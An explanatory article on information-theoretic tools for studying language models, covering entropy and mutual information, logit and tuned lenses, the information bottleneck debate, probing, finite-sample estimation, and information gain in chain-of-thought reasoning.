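# Information theory as a tool for understanding language model behaviour

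## Entropy, mutual information and reading a model layer by layer

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to study communication. Its basic quantities are entropy, which measures how uncertain something is, and mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Both apply to anything that has a probability distribution, and language models produce many such distributions. After each token (a word or piece of a word), a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers use information theory to reduce those numbers, and the text that a model writes, to a few quantities that they can compare across layers, tasks and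 models.

The discussion below draws mainly on four studies. Conklin and Smith's *Representations as Language* (preprint, June 2024) examines whether the internal vectors of small models become systematically organised during training, and whether that organisation predicts how well a model handles unfamiliar sentences. Dombrowski and Corlouer's *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* (LLMs and Cognition workshop, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) looks for differences in internal processing between lying and truth-telling. Ton, Taufiq and Liu's *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (preprint, November 2024) examines which steps of a model's written reasoning bring it closer to the correct answer. *Entropy-Lens*, by Ali, Caso and colleagues (preprint, revised February 2026), tracks the uncertainty of the next-token prediction through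 the layers of released models.

These researchers studied three different things. Conklin and Smith studied representations, the vectors that encode each token at a given layer. Dombrowski and Corlouer, as well as Ali and colleagues, studied layer predictions, the next-token distributions produced by applying the model's final output step to an intermediate layer. Ton and colleagues studied the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

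"Entropy" can mean different quantities in different studies, because they compute it for different random variables. The entropy of representations is high when the vectors for many tokens spread widely over the available space. The entropy of a layer's prediction is high when, at a single position in the text, many next tokens have similar probabilities. The first can be high while the second is low, as when a model spreads the vectors for a million tokens across its space but makes a near-certain prediction from each of them.

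### The quantities and their formulas

Let $X$ be a random variable that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$. Its **entropy** is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

The term $-\log p(x)$ is larger for less likely outcomes, so entropy is the average surprise. Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats (about 1.44 bits each) with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. With $n$ possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, at $\log n$.

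**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$:

$$H(X\mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log p(x\mid y).$$

**Mutual information** is the difference that this knowledge makes:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

Mutual information is never negative and is the same in both directions. Suppose the answer to a problem is equally likely to be any of four numbers, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A reasoning step that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information between the step and the answer is 1 bit.

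**Conditional mutual information** is the same reduction for someone who already knows a further variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z).$$

A later step that only excludes the same two numbers again adds 0 bits, given the earlier step. Conditional mutual information can also be larger than unconditional mutual information. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and $X$ is whether they match, either coin alone gives no information about $X$, but once one coin is known, the other gives a full bit. Similarly, a reasoning step may seem uninformative by itself but be decisive in combination with another.

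A short proof in *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025), a paper on shortening chains of thought, shows the definitions at work. Let $S_j$ be one reasoning step, $A$ the final solution, $S_{<j}$ the steps before $S_j$, and $R$ all the other steps, earlier and later. Then

$$I(S_j;A\mid R) = H(S_j\mid R) - H(S_j\mid R,A) \le H(S_j\mid R) \le H(S_j\mid S_{<j}).$$

The first inequality holds because the entropy of discrete text is never negative. The second holds because $R$ includes $S_{<j}$, and extra knowledge cannot raise uncertainty on average. A step that is almost certain given the earlier steps can therefore add little information about the answer beyond what the other steps already give. The bound does not show that a high-entropy step is informative, since such a step may be noise. It also does not show what happens when someone deletes a predictable step that the model needed to write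 the later ones. The quantity $H(S_j\mid S_{<j})$ is an entropy of written steps and is distinct from the other entropies discussed.

Terms, like symbols, can mean different things in different papers. Ton and colleagues use "information gain" for the conditional mutual information between a reasoning step and the correct answer, given the reasoning so far, so a high value is a good sign. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the same term for $H(C) - H(C\mid Q)$, the drop in the entropy of the chain of thought $C$ when the question $Q$ is known. A high value there means that the chain draws mostly on the question and adds little to it.

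The remaining quantities compare distributions with one another. The **KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $Q$ when the outcomes follow $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ from the one they would have if they were independent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out both forms in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and warn that such quantities do not by themselves establish causes.

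**Jensen–Shannon divergence** removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Conklin and Smith use it to measure how far the representations of one word are from those of all other words.

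**Cross-entropy loss** is the quantity that training usually minimises. If a model gives the probability $q(y\mid x)$ to the right answer $y$ for an input $x$, its loss is the average negative log probability, and this splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log q(Y\mid X)] = H(Y\mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X))\big].$$

The first part is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove, and the second is the penalty for predicting with $q$ when the true distribution is $p$. The average loss is therefore never lower than the true conditional entropy, and it comes close only if the predictor is good. This gap matters because researchers often can estimate an entropy only by using a trained predictor. They then measure something closer to *usable information*, the part that a given class of predictors can extract.

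### The residual stream and the logit lens

Layer predictions depend on a particular feature of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all layers communicate. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Leaving out some rescaling, its value after layer $\ell$ is

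$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}(a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ the output of the attention part of layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of its perceptron.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding. This produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Seen from an intermediate layer, the final logits are therefore

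$$\text{LayerNorm}\big[h_\ell + \text{all later updates}\big]\,W_U.$$

The logit lens consists of setting the later updates to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

After softmax, this is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The technique dates from 2020 and first worked on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2's layer predictions converge more or less steadily on the final output.

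### A four-token example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens, "mat", "sofa", "floor" and "the", and is given the text "The cat sat on the". Suppose also that the logit lens gives the following predictions at three layers, with the probabilities in the same order as the tokens.

| Layer | Layer prediction | Entropy | KL divergence from the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 bits | 1.76 bits |
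| Middle | (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) | 1.75 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Final | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.24 bits | 0 |

The entropy of the middle layer is $0.5\times1 + 0.25\times2 + 0.125\times3 + 0.125\times3 = 1.75$ bits. At the final layer, "mat" contributes about 0.04 bits and each of the other three tokens about 0.07, for a total of 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely candidates, which is 4 at the early layer, about 3.4 at the middle layer and about 1.2 at the final layer. Ali and colleagues call the sequence (2, 1.75, 0.24) an entropy profile.

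In the KL divergence, $P$ is the final distribution and $Q$ is the earlier layer's. At the early layer every token has a surprise of 2 bits, so subtracting the final distribution's entropy gives a divergence of $2 - 0.24 = 1.76$ bits. At the middle layer the average surprise, weighted by the final distribution, is $0.97\times1 + 0.01\times2 + 0.01\times3 + 0.01\times3 = 1.05$ bits, and the divergence is 0.81 bits. Reversing the roles gives 2.99 and 1.59 bits, so a KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution came first.

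If "mat" is the right continuation, the cross-entropy loss at this position falls from 2 bits at the early layer to 1 at the middle layer and 0.04 at the final layer. Between the early and middle layers, the entropy hardly changes, while the loss and the divergence each drop by about a bit. Entropy measures only how spread out a distribution is. Ali and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order and entropy does not need one. The disadvantage is that two layers can have the same entropy while predicting different tokens. A layer that gives 0.97 to "the" and 0.01 to each other token has an entropy of 0.24 bits, the same as the final layer, but its KL divergence from the final layer is 6.34 bits.

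### Why the plain logit lens can mislead

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, the logit lens's top prediction is often the input token, the one the model has just received. Entropy measured at these layers would be hard to interpret, because a low value could come from an early commitment to an answer or from the lens returning the input. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions on a sample passage before layer 21.

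Belrose and colleagues also measured a systematic bias in the lens. They averaged the probability it gives to each vocabulary item over a large body of text, did the same for the model's actual output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias of several bits is too large to ignore when the quantity under study is itself only a few bits.

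They trace the problem to two causes. First, the lens replaces the later updates with zero. If those updates are far from zero on average, the model may depend on their average as a fixed correction, which the lens leaves out. The second cause, which they call representation drift, is that how vectors vary across dimensions changes from layer to layer, and differs more the further apart two layers are. A few dimensions with very large variance make this worse, since they appear at some depths and not at others. $W_U$ fits the vectors of the last layer, so the lens is most likely to garble the early layers, which are furthest from it.

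The tuned lens is their repair. For each layer they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, with the model itself frozen, and apply them before the usual output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The constant stands in for the missing average of the later updates, and the matrix translates from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the final layer. Training minimises the KL divergence of the lens's prediction from the model's final output. It uses this target because a lens trained on the true next token could learn facts about language that the model never learned, and would then overstate what the layer contains. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) across the models tested. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked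 nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of the same model, as one trained on Vicuna directly.

Because the tuned lens is trained to anticipate the model's final output, it can miss intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it misses them more than the logit lens does. Entropy profiles from the two lenses are therefore not interchangeable.

A lens may also extract information that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested this by finding the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens and removing them from the model's hidden states. Removing those directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. This is good evidence that the lens and the model rely on overlapping features, but it does not show that the lens's prediction at any particular layer helps produce the model's answer.

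A newer method, the Jacobian lens, approaches that question more directly. Barez and colleagues credit it to Gurnee and colleagues (2026). It multiplies the vector at a layer by a matrix before applying the unembedding. The matrix records how, on average, a small change at that layer alters the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions. The result is an estimate of which tokens the current state will promote later on, and these need not include the next token. The method works best in the middle of a network, at roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In early layers, its output is also noisy and hard to interpret.

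## What theory says can be measured inside a network

Lenses turn a layer's vectors into predictions. Researchers have also tried to measure how much information those vectors hold about the input and about the right answer, and how these amounts change during training. Much of this work starts from the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and co-workers introduced in 1999 for extracting the part of one variable that is relevant to another.

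### The information bottleneck

Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ the label to predict from it, and $T$ a representation of $X$. A good representation keeps what helps to predict $Y$ and discards the rest. The bottleneck method looks for the mapping from $X$ to $T$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. Suppose $X$ is a photograph and $Y$ is whether it shows a cat, with both answers equally likely. A full copy of the photograph and a single yes-or-no digit both give 1 bit about $Y$, but the copy can hold millions of bits about $X$ and the digit holds 1.

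Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this to neural networks. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so the label, the input and the layers form a chain $Y \to X \to T_1 \to T_2 \to \dots$. The **data processing inequality** says that no layer in such a chain has more information about the label than the layer before. The proof expands $I(Y;T_1,T_2)$ in two ways:

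$$I(Y;T_1) + I(Y;T_2\mid T_1) = I(Y;T_2) + I(Y;T_1\mid T_2).$$

$T_2$ contains no information about $Y$ beyond what $T_1$ contains, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(Y;T_1) \ge I(Y;T_2)$. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information about the label from one layer to the next, because attention brings in information from other positions.

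Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that networks must compress their inputs to generalise to new data. They relied on a bound on how far an estimate from $n$ examples can exceed the true information a representation has about $Y$. The bound is proportional to $2^{I(X;T)}/\sqrt{n}$, so removing one bit of information about the input gives the same guarantee with a quarter of the examples. Because the bound describes the worst case, a network that keeps all the information about its input loses the guarantee but may still generalise.

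Two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks first fit and then compress. They trained very small networks, with at most 12 units per layer, to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They estimated mutual information by dividing the range of each unit's tanh output, −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and counting how often each combination of bins occurred. The layers gained information about the label over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over the thousands of epochs that followed.

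Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss of information to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each update from a random part of the data. Once the error is small, the updates are mostly noise, and the weights drift at random among settings that fit the data. They believed the resulting compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label.

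### Compression depends on the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and with two estimators that do not use bins.

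They explained the difference with a model of a single hidden unit. The input $X$ follows a standard normal distribution, the unit computes $\tanh(wX)$ for some weight $w$, and the experimenter sorts the output into 30 bins. With $w = 0.01$, nearly every output falls into the two bins next to zero, and the binned output carries 1 bit of information about $X$. With $w = 1$, the outputs spread over all 30 bins, and the information rises to about 4.9 bits. With $w = 1000$, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, and the information falls back to about 1 bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. The unit itself loses no information at any of these weights, because tanh is strictly increasing and each output comes from exactly one input.

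Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression, and whether compression helps networks generalise. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness. Linear networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data overfitted while they compressed. These were small networks on artificial tasks, but they are enough to refute a general law. The results did support a narrower version of the idea. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network lost information about the irrelevant inputs while it learned the relevant ones, although its total information about the input did not fall.

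### Why a deterministic network has nothing to compress

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made a more basic objection. Once training has fixed the weights, an ordinary network always gives the same $T$ for the same $X$. If $X$ takes finitely many values and no two of them produce the same $T$, then $T$ identifies $X$, so $H(X\mid T) = 0$ and

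$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X\mid T) = H(X).$$

This value does not depend on the weights. Goldfeld and colleagues note that tanh and other strictly increasing functions keep distinct inputs distinct for all but a negligible set of weights. The true mutual information in the experiment with 4,096 equally likely patterns was therefore 12 bits in every layer at every epoch. If $X$ is continuous, the mutual information is infinite, because a real number has unlimited digits.

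Binning changes the quantity. The bin is also a fixed function of the input, so $H(\text{Bin}(T)\mid X) = 0$ and

$$I(X;\text{Bin}(T)) = H(\text{Bin}(T)).$$

The binned estimate is high when the vectors are spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few, so it measures clustering at a resolution the experimenter chooses. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves for the original network flattened towards 12 bits.

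Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden unit, during training as well as measurement, so that training could change the quantity they measured. In a noisy version of the tanh network, information about the input rose and then fell as vectors of the same class moved closer together. When they constrained the weights so that the units did not saturate, this compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98 per cent instead of 97. The result supports Saxe and colleagues' view that networks can generalise without compression. Goldfeld and colleagues partly disagreed with them about activation functions, because a two-neuron network with a variant of ReLU also compressed, which showed that clustering does not require saturation.

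Defenders of the bottleneck account can reply that it always included noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had written that mutual information cannot distinguish simple deterministic functions from complex ones, and that adding small noise solves this problem. Saxe and colleagues answered that the networks in question contained no such noise, so the amount assumed is arbitrary. They described linear networks that compute exactly the same function but have different mutual information under the same assumed noise.

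Later measurements disagree about whether the two phases occur. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both fitting and compression in a ReLU network on MNIST. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase in a noisy network, and the number of smaller phases seemed to vary between layers. The two-phase pattern is therefore not a general property of deep learning. There is better evidence for clustering, which is what a binned estimate measures in a deterministic network. Conklin and Smith accept this interpretation of their own estimator, which bins each dimension of a transformer's vectors separately.

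### Language models keep the whole prompt

It was not obvious that the argument about deterministic networks would carry over to language models, since several parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts nevertheless almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof has three steps:

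1. The distance between the vectors for two given prompts is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume.
2. For any two prompts, some parameter setting separates them, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialisation then avoids the exceptional set with probability one.
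3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend regions of parameter space but does not flatten them into a set with no volume, so training preserves the property.

They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer tested. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

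Combined with Goldfeld and colleagues' argument, this result means that the mutual information between a prompt and its last-token vector equals the entropy of the prompt. This value is the same for untrained and trained models, so it cannot be used to measure what a model has learned.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the internal vectors to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding does not seem to be a serious problem for the theorem in practice, but distinct vectors can still be very close. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart. That difference is enough to identify a prompt in principle,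 but it may be too small for a later layer or a simple classifier to use.

### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a representation. A successful probe is usually taken as evidence that the representation encodes the property. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, examined this practice with the data processing inequality. A representation is a function of the sentence, so it cannot hold more information about a label than the sentence does:

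$$I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X).$$

In Shannon's sense, a language model adds no grammatical information to a sentence. If its vectors also identify the sentence, they contain exactly as much grammatical information as the text does.

The entropy of the labels minus the probe's cross-entropy loss is a lower bound on $I(Y;T)$, so a more powerful probe gives a tighter bound. But in the limit, the best probe would reconstruct the sentence and parse it from scratch, and we would learn nothing from its success about how the model organises language.

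Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing representations instead. They apply a *control function* $c$, which removes something from $T$, and measure the difference $I(Y;T) - I(Y;c(T))$. For example, if $c$ replaces each vector with a fixed vector for that word, the difference is the information that comes from context. They estimate it by subtracting the loss of a probe on $T$ from the loss of a probe on $c(T)$. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the error of this estimate is the difference between two KL divergences, which measure how far each probe is from the true distribution. If the divergence is 0.3 bits for the probe on $T$ and 0.1 bits for the probe on $c(T)$, the estimate is 0.2 bits too low. If the values are swapped, it is 0.2 bits too high, so the estimate, unlike a single probe's result, is not a guaranteed lower bound on the true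 value.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed what the probe measures to the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe itself. One version of the code sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block, so a probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks poorly and uses more bits. The labels take fewer bits to send when the property is easy to extract than when the probe must memorise it.

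In one of their tests, a probe on a single layer reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on a control task that gives each word a random tag. Judged by accuracy, the layer encodes the random tags better. Description length, where shorter is better, reverses the ranking, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limits of the predictor into the definition of information. Choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest average loss that any of its members can reach:

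$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y\mid T)\big].$$

Usable information is the improvement over the best member of the class that ignores $T$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For smaller classes it can be lower, and it can also depend on which variable is being predicted from the other. For example, it may be easy to decode a message with the key but hard to work out the key from the message and its encoded form.

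Computation can increase usable information. Let $A$ and $B$ be two fair coins, coded 0 and 1, and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ. The pair determines $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear classifier that sees only $A$ and $B$ can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. Suppose a layer computes the product $AB$, which a linear classifier cannot compute itself, and adds it to the representation. Since $Y = A + B - 2AB$, a linear classifier can now predict $Y$ perfectly, and the usable information becomes 1 bit. The data processing inequality still holds, because the mutual information was 1 bit throughout.

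By this definition, a failed probe shows only that probes of its class could not extract the property, which may still be present. A successful probe shows that probes of its class can extract the property, though the model itself may not use it.

### Errors from finite samples

Even a well-chosen quantity has to be estimated from data. The simplest estimate treats the observed frequency of each outcome as its probability. This underestimates entropy on average, because chance makes a small sample look more uneven than the distribution it came from. The standard fix is the **Miller–Madow correction**, which adds $(K-1)/(2N)$ nats, where $N$ is the sample size and $K$ is the number of different outcomes observed. The results for four tosses of a fair coin, whose true entropy is 1 bit, are as follows.

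| Heads in four tosses | Probability | Counting estimate (bits) | Corrected estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Estimates of mutual information tend instead to be too high. If you toss two independent coins together twice, there is a 25% chance that both land differently the second time. The coins then look perfectly related, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, when the true value is 0. The correction raises this average to 0.34 bits, because two tosses can show at most two of the four possible combinations. Conklin and Smith apply the correction to one dimension at a time, which suits it because there are few bins and many samples.

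Binning many dimensions jointly soon becomes impossible. Ten units with 30 bins each have about 590 trillion combinations. If each of $N$ samples lands in its own cell, the estimated entropy is $\log N$ whatever the network does. Goldfeld and colleagues found this in an image network. Even with two bins per unit, the estimate stayed near 9.21 nats, the logarithm of 10,000, in every layer throughout training. They also developed an estimator for noisy networks with a proven error bound, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of units. For a network at most 12 units wide, the bound required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the results.

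McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that any lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can be at most of the order of $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, whichever estimator is used. The reason resembles the birthday problem. A thousand draws from a million equally likely outcomes contain no repeats about 61 per cent of the time, and a thousand draws from a vastly larger set almost never contain any. A thousand draws without repeats are therefore not enough to show that the entropy is much above 20 bits, the entropy of a million equally likely outcomes. By the same reasoning, a million samples can certify roughly 40 bits, far less than the 312 bits in a uniformly random sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

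The limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. Nikolaou and colleagues could show that a vector holds its entire prompt because they used the model's weights as well as samples of its output. The limit also matters much less when the target has few possible values. A choice among 45 parts of speech has at most 5.5 bits of entropy and a true-or-false label has at most 1, so a few thousand examples can support a useful lower bound if the predictor is good.

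## Information gain in chain-of-thought reasoning: the theory

A chain of thought can go wrong at a single step, and paying people to check every step is expensive. A cheaper method is to judge a step by whether the chains that contain it end in the right answer, but this can mark a correct step as wrong because of an error elsewhere. In a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Ton and colleagues proposed measuring each step's information gain, which is how much easier the step makes it to predict the correct answer. Their method needs only questions and their correct final answers. They argue that a correct step should have positive information gain and that a wrong step should not.

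### States and tasks

Ton and colleagues divide a prompt into an initial state $X_0$, which is the information supplied, and a task $\lambda$, which is what to do with it. An update rule $\Lambda$ gives the state that results from performing the task correctly:

$$X_1 = \Lambda(X_0,\lambda).$$

The correct answer $Y$ is the part of the final state that the question asks for. Some questions have several correct responses, so the new state can be random.

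Their example is to find $z = 2(u+v)$ for $u = 12$ and $v = 13$. The initial state is "u = 12, v = 13". Addition adds "u + v = 25" to it, doubling then adds "z = 50", and the answer is the value of $z$. With $\lambda_1$ for the addition and $\lambda_2$ for the doubling, the whole task is $\lambda_1\circ\lambda_2$, read from left to right. The update rule must be *compositionally consistent*, which means that performing the whole task gives the same result as performing its parts in order:

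$$\Lambda(X_0,\lambda_1\circ\lambda_2) \overset{d}{=} \Lambda(\Lambda(X_0,\lambda_1),\lambda_2).$$

The $d$ above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution.

Every task must be a sequence of **primitive tasks**, and only one selection of them may produce it, though their order can vary. Ton and colleagues compare primitive tasks to the basis vectors of a vector space and suggest the basic arithmetic operations as an example. The example doesn't quite fit the definition, because doubling 25 can be done by multiplication or by addition (25 + 25).

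The **span** of a set of tasks consists of every task achievable by performing members of the set in sequence. A task outside the span is **unidentifiable** in that set. For example, a model that has learned only to add two numbers can also add three, by adding twice, but computing square roots is outside the span of addition.

Whether a task is unidentifiable can depend on the input. A model may add two-digit numbers reliably but fail on ten-digit ones. In an appendix, Ton and colleagues suggest defining unidentifiability relative to a distribution of initial states, so that addition could be unidentifiable only for ten-digit numbers. They leave this dependence out of their notation.

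Another appendix covers tasks outside mathematics. In Blocks World, a planning puzzle about piles of blocks, the primitive tasks could be "stack", "unstack" and "move". For commonsense questions, the appendix proposes causal, temporal and spatial reasoning. These are much less like primitive tasks, because "causal reasoning" is a category of steps and does not specify what state should result from a given input. According to the appendix, such extensions may strain the assumptions and are left to future work.

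### The two assumptions

The **branching assumption** concerns two tasks that share their first $k-1$ steps. At step $k$, one of them requires an operation outside the span of the other's steps. Let $X_i$ be the states of one task from that step on, and $X'_j$ those of the other. The assumption is that

$$X_i \perp X'_j \mid X_{k-1} \qquad \text{for all } i,j \ge k,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once the last shared state is known, the results on one branch give no information about the results on the other. For someone who knows that $u = 12$ and $v = 13$, the product 156 gives no further information about the sum.

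The **execution assumption** concerns what the model actually does, marked with a superscript $M$. Let $\Gamma^M$ be the primitive tasks available in its training data. The model's update rule $\Lambda^M$ must be compositionally consistent, and for every state $x_0$ and task $\lambda$ there must be some task $\hat\lambda$ in the span of $\Gamma^M$ such that

$$\Lambda^M(x_0,\lambda) \overset{d}{=} \Lambda(x_0,\hat\lambda).$$

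Under this assumption, the model always performs some learned task correctly, though it may be the wrong task. For example, a model that has learned to multiply but not to add might respond to $12 + 13$ with 156. This is weaker than assuming that models always follow instructions they have learned, but it is still a strong assumption, because an error in a single digit is hard to describe as performing a different task correctly.

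### Why later steps add nothing

Let the requested task be $\lambda = \lambda_1\circ\dots\circ\lambda_T$, and let $\lambda_k$ be the first step outside the span of $\Gamma^M$. Under the two assumptions, the theorem is that

$$Y \perp X^M_j \mid X^M_{j-1} \qquad \text{for all } j \ge k.$$

From step $k$ onwards, no step adds information about the correct answer beyond what the previous state contained. The argument goes as follows:

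1. By the execution assumption, the model's states are distributed like those of a correct run of a substitute task $\hat\lambda$, built entirely from learned steps.
2. No sequence of learned steps produces $\lambda_k$, so the substitute must depart from the requested task at step $k$ or earlier.
3. By the branching assumption, the correct answer and the model's later states are connected only through the last state that the two runs share. The state $X^M_{j-1}$ either is that shared state or lies between it and $X^M_j$. Once $X^M_{j-1}$ is known, $X^M_j$ therefore adds nothing about $Y$.

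For the model that cannot add, $k = 1$. It writes 156 for the sum and 312 for $z$, and neither number should add information about 50. The second step correctly doubles 156, but 156 is the wrong sum.

The proof allows the substitute task to depend on the input. This may leave a gap in the argument, because the model's choice of substitute could reveal information about the input, and so about the answer. There is no such gap if every state includes the original prompt.

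The theorem implies that, under its assumptions, step $i$ was identifiable if it or any later step has a positive gain. A gain of zero does not show that a step was unidentifiable, or even wrong. Ton and colleagues nevertheless use low gains to flag errors, and that use needs experimental support.

### From mutual information to log probabilities

In terms of log probabilities, and without the superscript $M$, the conditional mutual information is

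$$\begin{aligned} I(Y;X_j\mid X_{j-1}) &= H(Y\mid X_{j-1}) - H(Y\mid X_j,X_{j-1}) \\ &= \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y\mid X_j,X_{j-1})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y\mid X_{j-1})]. \end{aligned}$$

If $X_j$ contains all of $X_{j-1}$, knowing both is the same as knowing $X_j$, and so

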